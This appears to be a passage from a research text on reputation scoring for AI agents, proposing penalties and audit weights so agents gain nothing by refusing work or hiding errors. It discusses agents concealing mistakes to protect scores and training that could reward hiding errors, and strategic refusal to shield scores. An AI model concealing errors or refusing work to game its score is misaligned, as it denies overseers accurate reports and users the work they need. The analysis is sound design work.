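
Ev-Trust let providers refuse work, but Wang and colleagues left refusals out of their strategy figures because they considered them irrelevant to trustworthiness. Those figures therefore can't show whether providers protected their scores by refusing work. Penalising refusals may be one way to discourage this. In RepuNet's energy game, staying out of the programme could harm an agent's reputation, and participation was 85 per cent with the full system and 19 per cent without it.

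An agent without access to the source ought to decline the task, so penalising every refusal would be a mistake. It would be better to judge each result against the usual success rate for that kind of task. If agents normally succeed at 60 per cent of hard tasks, one that succeeds at 70 per cent earns an average credit of 0.1 for each hard task it accepts, and forgoes that credit when it refuses. The system, not the agent, should decide which tasks count as hard.

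### Hiding mistakes and reporting them

An agent can also protect its score by concealing an error or by not mentioning one it has noticed. None of the four experiments measured either behavior. The risk is clearest when an operator uses the score as a reward in training. An error that escapes the audit then earns the same reward as a correct answer, so training could make the agent better at hiding errors as well as at avoiding them.

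A lighter penalty for self-reported faults would reduce this incentive. Let L be the penalty for a fault that an audit finds, p the chance that the audit finds it, and s the penalty for reporting it voluntarily. Reporting is the better choice if

s < p × L

Suppose the researcher notices after publication that the 40 per cent it reported should have been 4 per cent. If an audit would catch the error a quarter of the time and lower its score by 0.1, staying silent lowers the score by 0.025 on average. Halving the penalty to 0.05 for a voluntary report would still leave silence the better choice. Reporting is better only if its penalty is below 0.025. If the penalty is only slightly below that, an error lowers the agent's score by almost as much on average as it would without the discount, so the discount does little to encourage carelessness.

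Counting all recorded errors equally makes the score a misleading estimate. Reported errors are as real as hidden ones, but hidden errors are recorded only if an audit finds them, so candid agents look worse. The table compares two agents that each make 10 errors in 100 tasks, with an audit that finds a quarter of the unreported errors.

| | Reports half its errors | Reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported errors | 5 | 0 |
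| Errors found by audit, on average | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Total recorded | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Total if each audited error counts four times | 10 | 10 |

Each error found by the audit should count four times, because it represents about four that the agent did not report, while a self-reported error should count once. With these weights, the estimates for both agents are correct, and an agent no longer gains on average by not reporting its errors. A small extra discount for self-reported errors would make reporting the better choice.

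The method depends on knowing how many errors the audit misses, which the designer can measure by planting errors. It is also harsh on short records, where one audited error would count as four, so each penalty still needs a cap. The discount should apply only to reports made before an investigation begins, and a report should never raise an agent's score, or agents could gain by making small errors and confessing to them. A report also shouldn't delay urgent action. An agent that admits to leaking a password deserves a smaller penalty, but somebody still has to change the password at once.
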